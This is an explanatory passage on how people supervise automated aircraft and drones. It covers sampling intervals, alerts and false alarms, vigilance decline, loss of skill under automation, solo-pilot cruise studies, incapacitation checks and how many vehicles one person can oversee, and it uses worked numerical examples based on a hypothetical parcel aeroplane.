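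The calculation assumes that the supervisor knows how fast the situation changes and that each look gives her the information she needs. It also requires her to measure her own time and the aeroplane's errors on the same scale. She can reasonably do this when an error wastes a few litres of fuel, but it is much harder when an error creates a small chance of losing the aeroplane.

People do not follow such a strategy exactly. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, asked participants to predict a randomly varying signal, which they could sample whenever they chose. The score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared error of the predictions. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when the best strategy required them, much as Senders's students looked too often at the slow dials.

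Supervisors of automated aircraft may not share this tendency to look more often than they need to. In both experiments the signals kept moving and people had something to do throughout, whereas the parcel supervisor may go for weeks without a problem. Moray (1980) warned in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* that there was very little direct research on supervising automatic systems, and that he had extrapolated most of his own advice from other tasks.

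### A deadline rule

Sheridan's method minimises an average loss, which works well when a late correction is only slightly worse than a prompt one. Some problems have a deadline instead, such as the 90 seconds available in cruise. Looking every two minutes, which seemed best for following the wind, leaves gaps much longer than the 78 seconds the supervisor has to notice such a problem.

Suppose the supervisor looks every T seconds, and a problem is equally likely to start at any moment between two looks. Her next look will then come at some time between 0 and T seconds later, with every value equally likely. If T is 78 seconds or less, she always looks in time. If T is longer, she looks in time in a share 78/T of cases, and

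share of problems missed = 1 − 78/T

The results below illustrate the rule at one problem in 50 flight hours. They treat every hour as cruise and use the parcel aeroplane's assumed numbers, not measurements from a real operation.

| Interval between looks | Share of problems missed | Missed problems per flight hour | Average time between missed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0% | 0 | None missed |
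| 2 minutes | 35% | 0.007 | 143 flight hours |
| 5 minutes | 74% | 0.0148 | 68 flight hours |

A supervisor who looked at the aeroplane every five minutes would miss about three problems in four. If she supervised four flight hours each working day, she would miss one about every three and a half weeks. On final approach, she has only 3 seconds to notice a problem. She would miss 70% of problems there even if she looked every 10 seconds, so she has to watch continuously.

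The rule assumes perfectly regular looks, which people rarely manage. Suppose the supervisor's gaps between looks alternate between 30 and 90 seconds, which still average 60. A problem that starts in the first 12 seconds of a long gap will wait more than 78 seconds for the next look. Those 12 seconds are 10% of each 120-second cycle, so she misses 10% of problems, whereas she would miss none if she looked every 60 seconds. A company that sets an interval should therefore limit the longest gap, and a timer on the screen would do this better than an instruction to look "about once a minute".

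The rule also assumes that one look is enough to recognise a problem. If she recognises a problem in only nine looks out of ten, she misses about 7% of problems when she looks every 60 seconds, because many of them leave time for only one look. Looking every 39 seconds gives her at least two looks within the 78 seconds, which reduces the missed share to 1% if the two looks fail independently.

In other respects the rule is too pessimistic, because some problems show signs before they become urgent. The line of thunderstorms on the parcel flight grew for some time before it threatened the aeroplane, so the supervisor could have seen it coming even if she checked the weather infrequently. For such problems, the time available starts when the first signs appear on her screen, and may be half an hour.

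### Monitoring by exception

Checking an aeroplane every minute for two hours is tedious, and in cruise the supervisor almost never finds anything wrong. Under monitoring by exception, software monitors the aeroplane instead. It can check hundreds of readings every second, so it quickly detects any problem it can recognise.

Suppose the parcel aeroplane has an alert that catches 99% of problems, sounds immediately, and always gets the supervisor's attention. With no scheduled looks, she would miss 1% of problems, or one every 5,000 flight hours. If she also looked every five minutes, she would catch about a quarter of the problems the alert misses. She would then miss 0.74% of problems, or one every 6,800 flight hours or so. With the same looks but no alert, she would miss one every 68 flight hours.

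Nearly all of this improvement comes from the alert. The five-minute looks add little, and may add less than calculated, because the calculation leaves out faults that both stop the alert and mislead the supervisor. If a frozen sensor feeds both the alert and her screen, for example, she will see the same normal reading however often she looks.

#### False alerts

Setting an alert's threshold closer to normal conditions usually lets it catch more problems, but also makes it sound more often when nothing is wrong. In the turbulence example, the aeroplane is more than 50 metres too high about 0.6% of the time. An alert set at 40 metres would warn earlier of a real climb away from the planned height, but in ordinary turbulence the aeroplane is above that threshold about 2.3% of the time.

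Because real problems are rare, false alerts can outnumber genuine ones. If the parcel aeroplane produces one false alert every 5 flight hours and has one problem every 50, only about one alert in 11 is genuine. Each false alert interrupts the supervisor's other work, though it also makes her look at the aeroplane.

The larger danger is that the supervisor starts to doubt the alerts. If she dismisses one genuine alert in ten and looks every five minutes, about 8% of problems are missed. That is roughly one every 620 flight hours, eleven times as many as before. She may also take longer to act while she confirms that an alert is real. An extra 20 seconds does no harm in cruise if the alert sounds promptly, but there is no time for it on final approach. A more sensitive alert can therefore make the flight less safe, even though it performs better when engineers test it alone.

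#### Problems the system cannot detect

The 99% figure depends on which problems the designers counted. If they inserted a hundred known faults and the alert caught 99, we would still know little about how well it catches faults that nobody thought to include. Some problems do not involve a fault. When the thunderstorms grew across the route, the parcel aeroplane was holding its planned track as instructed, so an alert that compared its position with the plan would not have gone off. A learned controller may also fail to detect that conditions have become unlike those it was trained on.

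The results change considerably if one problem in five is a kind the alert cannot detect and the alert catches 99% of the rest.

| Arrangement | Share of problems missed | Average time between missed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Looks every 5 minutes, no alert | 74% | 68 flight hours |
| Alert catches 99%, no looks | 1% | 5,000 flight hours |
| Alert catches 99%, looks every 5 minutes | 0.74% | 6,800 flight hours |
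| Same, but the supervisor dismisses 1 genuine alert in 10 | 8% | 620 flight hours |
| Same looks and no dismissals, but the alert cannot detect 1 problem in 5 | 15% | 320 flight hours |

In the last case, improving the alert from 99% to 99.9% on the problems it can detect would make almost no difference. Looking every minute would make a large difference, provided the supervisor can see on her screen the problems the alert cannot detect. The company could also add a separate alert for a known gap, such as one that compares the route with the latest weather, so that software can catch some of these problems.

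### A drift that never triggers an alert

A slow drift is harder for monitoring by exception to catch. Suppose a navigation error makes the parcel aeroplane's estimate of its position drift sideways at 1 metre per second. The autopilot corrects for this false movement, so the aeroplane moves off its route at the same speed in the opposite direction. An alert is set to sound if the aeroplane is more than 500 metres from its route, but it uses the aeroplane's own estimate, which stays on the route, so the alert does not sound. After 50 minutes the aeroplane is 3 kilometres off its route and, in this example, too close to high ground for any correction to work.

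The alert detects none of these drifts, however long they last. Looking more often doesn't help if the supervisor's map shows the aeroplane's own estimate of its position, because the aeroplane appears to be where it should be. She has to compare that estimate with an independent one, such as a radar position from air traffic control. A position that the aeroplane broadcasts would repeat the error.

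If she can make that comparison, she doesn't need to make it often. Suppose she can recognise a gap between the two positions once it reaches 900 metres, which happens after 15 minutes of drift. If she has 50 minutes available and needs 12 seconds to respond, she can leave almost 35 minutes between comparisons and still catch the drift in time. Comparing the positions every half hour is little work, and it would still protect against drift if the company dropped the one-minute looks and relied on alerts for everything else.

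The supervisor must measure the gap itself, not how much it has changed since her last look. If she checks every five minutes, the gap grows by only 300 metres between checks, too little for her to recognise as a change. If she compares each picture only with the previous one, she may accept a drift that she would have noticed at once after half an hour away.

A computer on the ground could compare the two positions continuously and alert her when they disagree. Monitoring by exception could then handle this drift. But the designers have to anticipate the drift before they can build the alert, and slow errors in fuel measurement, engine power or the altimeter would each need their own independent comparison.

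## How long a person can keep watching

A timer can remind the parcel supervisor to look at her screen every minute, but she may still miss what is on it. People detect a smaller share of rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have measured it since the 1940s, but they still disagree about its causes and how much it matters outside the laboratory.

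### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators worked eight-hour shifts, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth noticed that they missed many targets after a fairly short time, according to Noyes's history of vigilance research. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a blank clock face with a single pointer that moved one step every second. Now and then the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key when it did.

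Each watch lasted two hours, as long as the parcel flight, with 12 double jumps in every half hour. Watchers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the last. Most of the increase had happened by the end of the first hour.

Mackworth also found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept performing close to their starting level. A telephone call in the middle of a watch, urging the watcher to do better, restored performance for a while.

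Noticing an event late can matter as much as missing it. In the 1970s, the FAA had 52 people watch a simulated air traffic radar for two hours. The screen showed 16 targets, and ten times every half hour the letters and numbers beside one of them changed. People took longer to respond as the session went on. A delay of a few seconds would matter much more to the parcel supervisor on final approach than in cruise.

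Detection can decline for several reasons. A tired watcher may find it harder to tell a double jump from a single one. She may also become more reluctant to report a jump because she has stopped expecting any, so her false reports fall too. Her mind may also wander for a few seconds. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021). A clearer display helps someone who can't make out the signal, but someone whose mind has wandered needs an interruption, such as a sound.

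### People watching drones

Mackworth's watchers had a signal every two and a half minutes on average, but drone supervisors can have much less to do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised simulated vehicles for four hours. They had to give input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted almost half the time.

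Distraction did not always ruin their performance. The best participant paid attention for most of the session, but the runner-up was distracted for almost a third of it and scored only 1% lower. He kept switching back to the display for just long enough to help the software when necessary. This strategy would suit the parcel aeroplane in cruise if no distraction lasted longer than 78 seconds, but it would fail on final approach.

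Military drone crews face night work and long rosters as well as boredom. Thompson and colleagues (2006) tested crews of the US Air Force's Predator drone before, during and after their shifts, and 92% of the pilots reported moderate to total boredom. In a 2008 survey of Predator crews by Tvaryanas and colleagues, about 40% reported a moderate to high chance of falling asleep at the controls of an armed aircraft.

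Boredom and lack of sleep need different remedies. A half-hour break can refresh someone who has stared at a quiet screen for too long, but it won't make up for a week of broken sleep. A company that limits the length of each watch therefore still needs a roster that gives its supervisors enough time to sleep.

### How much of the decrement is real

Some psychologists doubt that Mackworth's result applies well to real work. Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that experimenters partly create the decline in performance, because they impose a dull task on people who cannot choose how to do it. A professional supervisor can decide where to look, has a reason to care about the result and usually has something else to do. The events she watches for may also be much more obvious than a pointer jumping two steps.

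These are good reasons not to apply Mackworth's percentages to an aircraft, but weaker reasons to expect people to monitor well, because trained operators were missing targets in wartime, which is why he began his research. The decrement is also hard to measure in a normal operation. The parcel supervisor meets a problem about once every two and a half weeks, so nearly all of her watches contain nothing to detect. The company would need years of records to learn whether she misses more problems in the second hour than in the first.

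### Bainbridge's argument

A supervisor who stays alert must also know what to do when she notices a problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that good automation makes this harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but her argument applies well to aircraft.

Designers automate a task because people make mistakes at it. They can automate only the parts they understand well enough to specify, so the operator keeps the parts that were too difficult. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

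Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's research to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the system behaves and an up-to-date understanding of what it is doing. Manual skills fade without use, and people gain and keep their knowledge of the system by operating it and seeing the results. Understanding what the system is currently doing takes time. Bainbridge noted that plant operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Automation removes the practice that maintained all three.

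The automation also tends to fail in unusual conditions, when the person needs more skill than normal. Each improvement removes some of the easier failures, so those left are rarer and harder, and the person handling them has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The first supervisors learned to do the job by hand, so the problem may stay hidden for a generation, until people without that experience replace them.

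*The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations* (2019), by ALPA, the largest US pilots' union, similarly claims that automation in airliners makes pilots less vigilant, hides changes in the aircraft's condition and lets skills fall into disuse.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) supports only part of this. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If that result holds more widely, supervisors should spend more of their practice time on working out what is wrong than on handling the controls.

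#### Training, rotation and engaging tasks

Pilots regularly use simulators to practise handling failures they may never meet in flight. This is the best remedy available for the loss of skill that Bainbridge describes, but instructors can only rehearse failures that somebody has thought of, and the incidents that Neogi and colleagues cite include many malfunctions with no procedure to rehearse. Bainbridge expected this problem and recommended teaching general strategies as well as set responses. Simulator sessions also do little for vigilance, because pilots in a simulator expect something to fail.

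Rotation helps with vigilance but has drawbacks. If two people took half-hour turns on the parcel flight, there would be three handovers, and after each one the new supervisor would know less about the flight than the person she replaced. The company would have to keep handovers well away from the approach. Each supervisor would also deal with only half of the problems, and so get less practice.

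The company could instead give the supervisor more to do, such as choosing between routes or agreeing changes with air traffic control. The work has to keep her thinking about the flight. Unrelated paperwork might keep her awake, but it would distract her from watching the aeroplane.

Another option is to insert false problems. Airport security systems do this by adding an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then telling the screener it was a test. An hourly test would give the parcel supervisor something to find and the company a record of how often she found it. The system would have to reveal the test before she sent a command to the real aeroplane, and cancel it at once if a real problem arose.

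#### Two supervisors

Suppose Anna supervises an aeroplane that makes an error every ten minutes, and Ben supervises one that makes an error once a year. Each supervises four flight hours a day for 220 days a year, or 880 hours in total. Assume that Anna catches 90% of the errors because she gets constant practice, and that Ben catches half because he gets almost none.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
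| Errors per year | 5,280 | 1 |
| Share caught | 90% | 50% |
| Errors missed per year | 528 | 0.5 |

Ben is a much worse supervisor, yet his aeroplane has about a thousand times fewer uncorrected errors. Bainbridge's argument is therefore a reason not to rely on Ben, rather than a reason to prefer unreliable software. If the company tested Ben in a simulator, where he expected trouble and caught 99% of the errors, it would predict that he would miss one error in a hundred years. In this example, he actually misses one every two years.

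The severity of the errors also matters. Most of Anna's errors might be small, such as a late turn, while Ben's occur when good software meets something it can't handle. If one in 10,000 of Anna's missed errors destroys the aeroplane and one in ten of Ben's does, each loses an aeroplane about once every 20 years. Ben's better software would then save a great deal of work, but the crash rate would be the same.

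Anna also faces the vigilance problem. She has six errors an hour to find, whereas Mackworth's watchers had 24 jumps an hour and still missed more of them as time went on. She needs breaks. Ben needs alerts, regular practice at diagnosing problems, and an aeroplane that can keep itself safe while he works out what has happened. The parcel supervisor's situation is more like Ben's than Anna's.

### One pilot awake in an airliner

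Airline pilots already watch alone for short periods. Under European guidance on "controlled rest", one pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes in cruise and then has 20 minutes to recover before taking control again. On very long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns sleeping.

Manufacturers want to introduce "extended minimum-crew operations", in which two pilots fly a long route and one watches alone in cruise while the other sleeps. Some flights that now carry three or four pilots could then carry two. Airbus and Dassault approached EASA about reduced crews in 2017, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on a plan to introduce reduced crews on long flights by 2025. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reports that the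 two manufacturers have argued only for solo flying in cruise, by pilots who meet higher standards of experience and health.

The main arguments for smaller crews are lower costs and a shortage of pilots. In *Single-pilot airline operations*, Harris (2023) cites estimates that removing one pilot would cut the cost of a flight by 2 to 4%. The highest estimate comes from the pilots' union. He also cites Boeing's forecast that airlines will need 612,000 new pilots between 2021 and 2040.

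#### What the European study found

EASA commissioned a study of whether solo cruise could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude that nobody can currently show that it would be. This does not establish that solo cruise is dangerous, partly because the manufacturers did not give the researchers details of all the systems they planned to use.

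The study assumed that one pilot would be alone for up to 150 minutes. A pilot who wakes from a deep sleep is groggy and thinks less clearly. This state, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes, according to research that Rutten and colleagues reviewed. Most emergencies require action much sooner, so the pilot on watch would have to handle the start of an emergency alone or with help from someone not yet fit to fly. Most pilots in one of the project's simulator experiments found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period. Several thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to wake during an emergency and take no part.

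*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate experiment with five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at three in the morning, and at half past six the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit. For two crews, the solo period lasted the full 150 minutes, and the first officers slept for an average of 99 minutes out of a possible 130. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

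The three crews with a newly woken first officer dealt with the fire as quickly as the two whose first officer had been awake for some time. In one of the three, though, the first officer judged himself unfit to help, and the captain completed the actions alone with more effort. The researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions but struggled to recruit them. With so few crews, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Captains also felt more tired and bored while flying alone than before or after, even though they had less to do.

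In a two-pilot cockpit, each pilot also checks the other's decisions. During one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion and noticed the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. Pilots who called their colleague back before the emergency had fully developed reported a lower workload than those who waited. This suggests waking the other pilot at the first sign of trouble, although doing so for every minor problem would leave that pilot with little sleep.

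Toilet breaks were also a serious obstacle. A pilot alone at the controls must stay strapped in, but healthy pilots average only a little more than two hours between visits, less than the planned 150 minutes. A pilot who couldn't wait would have to hand the controls to a colleague who might still be groggy.

The savings are also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit unless regulators allow two-pilot crews longer duty periods, and they found no sign that regulators planned to.

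#### The dispute since the study

*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that in January 2025, before the study ended, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness. It says this technology must first prove its benefit in normal flights with two pilots. This order seems sensible because a faulty alertness monitor does much less harm when a second pilot is in the cockpit.

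Pilot unions called the result "a clear validation" of their concerns but "not a final verdict", in a statement published in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. ALPA's *RCO Update the Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) warns that the pressure for smaller crews continues. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs and manufacturers in selling aircraft, but they also disagree about the safety standard. Manufacturers and EASA aim for safety equal to today's, whereas the European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, argues that new technology should make flying safer.

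Both sides could cite the association's latest survey, in which 76.8% of 7,200 European pilots reported at least one microsleep, a brief involuntary sleep, while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks, according to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026). A director of the consultancy behind the survey cautioned that it records pilots' own accounts, not measured incidents, according to Mediafax's *Trei din patru piloți europeni recunosc că au ațipit în cockpit*. Tired pilots may also have been more willing to answer.

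If the figure is even roughly right, a second pilot often keeps a flight safe while the other is asleep. Manufacturers could reply that proper sleep during cruise would leave pilots less tired, but the European study could not determine whether it would. Of the respondents, 24.2% also said that when they are too fatigued to fly, they fly anyway and don't report it, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a lone pilot to admit to being tired.

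### Checking the person

In January 2024, the first officer of a Batik Air Airbus A320 fell asleep while alone on watch during an Indonesian flight. The captain was resting with the first officer's agreement. The captain woke about 28 minutes after the crew's last recorded radio call and found the aeroplane off its route. It landed safely.

Some aircraft check whether their pilots are still alert. On the Boeing 777, if the pilots haven't used certain switches or transmitted on the radio for a set time, a computer displays a message prompting them to respond. If nobody does, the message becomes a caution and then a warning with a sound. Some light aircraft that fly at high altitude prompt the pilot to confirm that he is alert, and descend automatically if he doesn't respond, in case he has lost consciousness from lack of oxygen.

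Pressing a button shows that a person is awake, but not that she is paying attention or thinking clearly. A fellow pilot can notice closing eyes, sweating or a strange decision, and can ask a question. Rutten and colleagues cite a simulation in which pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect that a colleague was incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found that cameras, heart-rate monitors and other sensors can't yet detect incapacitation as well as a fellow pilot can, especially when the impairment is only partial. Software that looks for illogical commands is of little use in cruise, when a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time. Cabin crew can check on the pilot, but only occasionally.

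A prompt every ten minutes would be a cheap safeguard for the parcel company. If the supervisor collapsed, an average of five minutes would pass before the next prompt. At one problem in 50 flight hours, the chance that a problem would start in those five minutes is 1 in 600. The company could accept that risk because collapses are very rare. Prompts are less reliable against drowsiness, which is common, because a drowsy supervisor may answer every prompt and still miss the problem.

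If nobody responds, the aircraft needs a way to land on its own. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which several small aircraft now carry, starts when a passenger presses a button or the system detects that the pilot is not responding. It chooses an airport based on the weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plan over the radio, lands and stops the engines. Airbus has tested a related system for airliners called DragonFly. *The barriers to single-pilot operations* (Skies, 2025) lists DragonFly among the technologies that might eventually support smaller crews.

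In December 2025, Garmin reported the first use of Autoland from activation to landing in a real emergency. A King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots on board. They put on oxygen masks, and Autoland activated itself. According to the operator, the pilots were fully conscious and chose to leave it in control until it had landed near Denver. The flight showed that Autoland can land an aircraft in an emergency among real traffic, but it did not test whether the system can recognise an incapacitated pilot, because neither pilot was incapacitated.

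The parcel aeroplane could use a similar system if its supervisor missed two prompts and no colleague took over. But an automatic landing can replace a missing person only while the aeroplane's own systems are working. If the navigation error from the earlier example had made its estimated position wrong by 3 kilometres, the aeroplane would begin its emergency approach 3 kilometres from where it should. The landing system would need an independent guide, such as a radio beam from the runway.

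## How many aircraft one person can supervise

The parcel supervisor has so far looked after one aeroplane, and on 24 flights out of 25 it has no problem that needs her. Her company would save money if she supervised several at once, and the extra work might relieve her boredom. How many she can handle depends on how often each aeroplane needs her, for how long, and how often two or more need her at the same time.

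### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use a formula called fan-out, which they first developed for ground robots, to estimate how many aircraft one person can supervise. The formula uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a supervisor can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an accepted level. Interaction time is how long she must then attend to it to restore that level.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

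Suppose a survey drone can fly alone for ten minutes before it strays from its search pattern, and its operator needs one minute to correct it. In those ten minutes she can attend to ten other drones for a minute each before returning to the first. She can therefore supervise 11 drones, a fan-out of 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11.

Fan-out depends on what performance counts as acceptable. If the operator tolerates larger deviations, the neglect time might double to 20 minutes, which would raise fan-out to 21 even though the drones would fly no better.

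With 11 drones, the operator also works without a pause. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone takes one minute in every 11, so seven drones keep the operator busy 64% of the time and eight keep her busy 73% of the time. By that standard, she can supervise at most seven drones.

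One operator could handle even 11 drones only if no two needed help at the same time. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, a drone waits an average of about two minutes for the operator when there are 11 drones, and about 50 seconds when there are seven.

For the parcel aeroplane, the formula gives an absurd fan-out of 501 aeroplanes. The aeroplane has one problem in 50 flight hours, or 3,000 minutes. Suppose the supervisor takes six minutes to settle each problem, because after her 12-second response puts the first correction into effect, she still has to find the cause, agree a new route with air traffic control and check that the aeroplane follows it. Fan-out is then 3,000 ÷ 6 + 1 = 501. The result is so high because problems are rare and the formula estimates only how much work fits into her day. It does not account for the deadline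 on each problem, which is 90 seconds in cruise.

### Time spent waiting for a person

Cummings and Mitchell improved the formula by including the time a vehicle spends waiting. A vehicle waits while the operator works out what to do about it, while she deals with another vehicle, and while she hasn't noticed that it needs help. They count the time she spends working out what to do as part of the interaction time and add the rest:

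fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each survey drone waits one minute for attention, fan-out falls from 11 to 6. If each waits four minutes, it falls to 3.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell simulated an attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people each supervised four aircraft in two half-hour sessions. Nine of them were officers or officer trainees, and none had flown drones operationally. The aircraft followed their planned routes by themselves, but the operators had to change the plans seven times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one. Each person used one of four displays, with three people per display. The simplest was a table of times, while the most automated version armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

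Once operators had selected an aircraft with a problem, they took 82 seconds on average to deal with it. Aircraft waited 35 seconds on average when they queued behind others, and 264 seconds when operators failed to notice the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

For the harder session, including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was 36% for the most automated display, on which people monitored by exception. Another display predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these users were not effectively controlling even four.

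Three people per display are too few to establish exact percentages. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the operators met several hours' worth of events in 30 minutes. Unnoticed problems caused most of the delay, and this finding is the most likely to hold elsewhere. Software that helps a supervisor act faster would do little to reduce that delay.

### When two aeroplanes need help at once

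Suppose the parcel company gives its supervisor ten aeroplanes and an alert that reports every problem immediately. Each aeroplane still has one problem in 50 hours, so she receives a call every five hours on average. While she spends six minutes (0.1 hours) on one aeroplane, the chance that at least one of the other nine calls is

1 − e^(−9 × 0.1 ÷ 50) ≈ 1.8%

About one call in 56 therefore overlaps with another. If she supervises for 880 hours a year, that happens roughly three times a year.

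If she always finishes with one aeroplane before starting on the next, the other may wait up to six minutes, but in cruise it can safely wait only 78 seconds. She would be too late in nearly four overlaps out of five, or about once every 3,600 flight hours. Overlaps alone would cause more failures than the alert in the earlier example, which missed one problem every 5,000 flight hours.

A supervisor dealing with one aircraft can do much better by breaking off to give another a 12-second command to turn or hold. This may keep the second aircraft safe until she can return to it, provided her screen shows which problem is more urgent. Even this is unlikely to work on final approach.

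Traffic conflicts leave supervisors little more time. Handling two simultaneous warnings from detect-and-avoid systems, one after the other at 12 seconds each, would take 24 of the 25 seconds that the US standard requires on average. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) report in *Multi-UAS HITL* that NASA's early research on these systems assumed no more than one aircraft per pilot. They expect supervisors of several aircraft to need different displays and more help from automation.

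People also find it hard to understand several events at once. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a design exercise in which 26 students watched recordings of simulated drone missions with on-screen explanations of what the drones were doing. When events happened simultaneously, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them. The designers then changed the display to give a detailed explanation only when the software's confidence in its decision was low.

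As the supervisor takes on more aeroplanes, overlapping problems become common long before she runs out of time. The figures below count only the six minutes she spends on each problem.

| Aeroplanes | Average time between calls | Chance that another call arrives during a call | Average time between overlaps | Share of her time spent on problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 hours | 0.4% | 4,200 hours | 0.6% |
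| 10 | 5 hours | 1.8% | 280 hours | 2% |
| 30 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5.6% | 30 hours | 6% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 18% | 2.8 hours | 20% |

Overlapping calls increase roughly with the square of the number of aeroplanes, because there are more calls and each is more likely to coincide with another. A supervisor with 100 aeroplanes would spend a fifth of her time on problems, far below the 70% mark, but two calls would overlap about every three hours.

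If two supervisors look after 20 aeroplanes together, instead of ten each, a call has to wait only when both are busy. About 0.07% of calls then have to wait, compared with 1.8% when each supervisor works alone. But both must know enough about all 20 aeroplanes to take over any of them.

Routine work may limit the number of aircraft one person can supervise more than emergencies do. The parcel supervisor watches every take-off and final approach continuously. If these take ten minutes of each two-hour flight, ten aeroplanes need 100 minutes of watching every two hours, or 83% of her time. The company can stagger departures to reduce overlap between these periods, but it can't control when engines fail.

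Separate supervisors could also handle take-off and landing. But handing aircraft over at those times can itself create excessive workload, according to *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*, a report by Aptima, which supports a NASA working group on flying several aircraft per person.

#### One storm, ten aeroplanes

The 1.8% figure assumes that problems on different aeroplanes occur independently. Suppose a line of thunderstorms grows across all ten routes, and the supervisor sees it half an hour before the aeroplanes reach it. At six minutes each, she can reroute five of them in time. She would not start on the tenth until 54 minutes after she saw the storms.

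When a storm crosses the routes of the ten aeroplanes one person supervises, she should expect ten calls from them within half an hour, which would almost never happen if their problems were independent. A failed satellite link, a loss of navigation signals or an error in the software that all ten aeroplanes run could have the same effect. A colleague may not be able to help, because the storm may be crossing the routes of the colleague's aeroplanes too.

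The designers could let the supervisor send one instruction to the whole fleet, or have each aeroplane turn back or hold until she gets to it. They would have to test this behaviour with all ten aeroplanes together, because a diversion that is safe for one could cause a traffic problem if all ten head for the same small airport.

### What simulations have found

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology have looked for a practical limit on how many drones one person can supervise. They flew five drones at once over a test range, each with its own supervisor, and then ran simulations in which one person monitored several. Operators said they could concentrate on only one problem at a time and would need automation to take over more of the routine work.

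The researchers also showed the operators still pictures of a screen laid out for ten vehicles. The operators thought that monitoring ten would significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station, according to an Aerospace America report on the team's conference presentation. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new display.

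A consultant who attended told the magazine that more than four aircraft "would be problematic". That claim goes further than the evidence, because the doubts about ten vehicles came from opinions about still pictures, not from counting what people missed. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said more cautiously that the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

Earlier tests of the same control station provide even less evidence about ratios, because each person controlled only one drone at a time. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) describes tests with six operators who flew simulated drones and seven who flew real ones.

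*NASA Study* (2024), by Chancey and Politowicz, describes an experiment on what a supervisor loses track of while she deals with something else. Thirty drone operators and pilots were to watch recordings of two or four air taxis, with interruptions from a memory task. At random moments the picture would freeze and they would answer questions about each aircraft's position, height and heading. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which students watched up to three videos of vehicles. Students who were interrupted understood the situation less well than the others, but noticed individual details about as often. The parcel supervisor may face the same difficulty when she returns to nine aeroplanes after six minutes on the tenth.

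In July 2026, NASA and Wisk Aero, a company developing an air taxi with no pilot on board, announced that they had completed a simulation in which one person supervised three aircraft. They linked Wisk's laboratory to a NASA control-tower simulator, and the aircraft followed fixed routes between two airfields near San Francisco. The supervisors talked to air traffic controllers, who used existing procedures to handle the aircraft alongside conventional traffic.

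The Wisk and NASA test included emergencies as well as routine flying. The researchers measured how quickly supervisors answered air traffic controllers, how long tasks were delayed and how well supervisors understood the situation, and they asked supervisors to rate their own workload. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports these measures but no results, so it is not yet evidence that one person can safely supervise three air taxis. The design is still valuable because it includes radio conversations, and a supervisor can't talk with two controllers at once.

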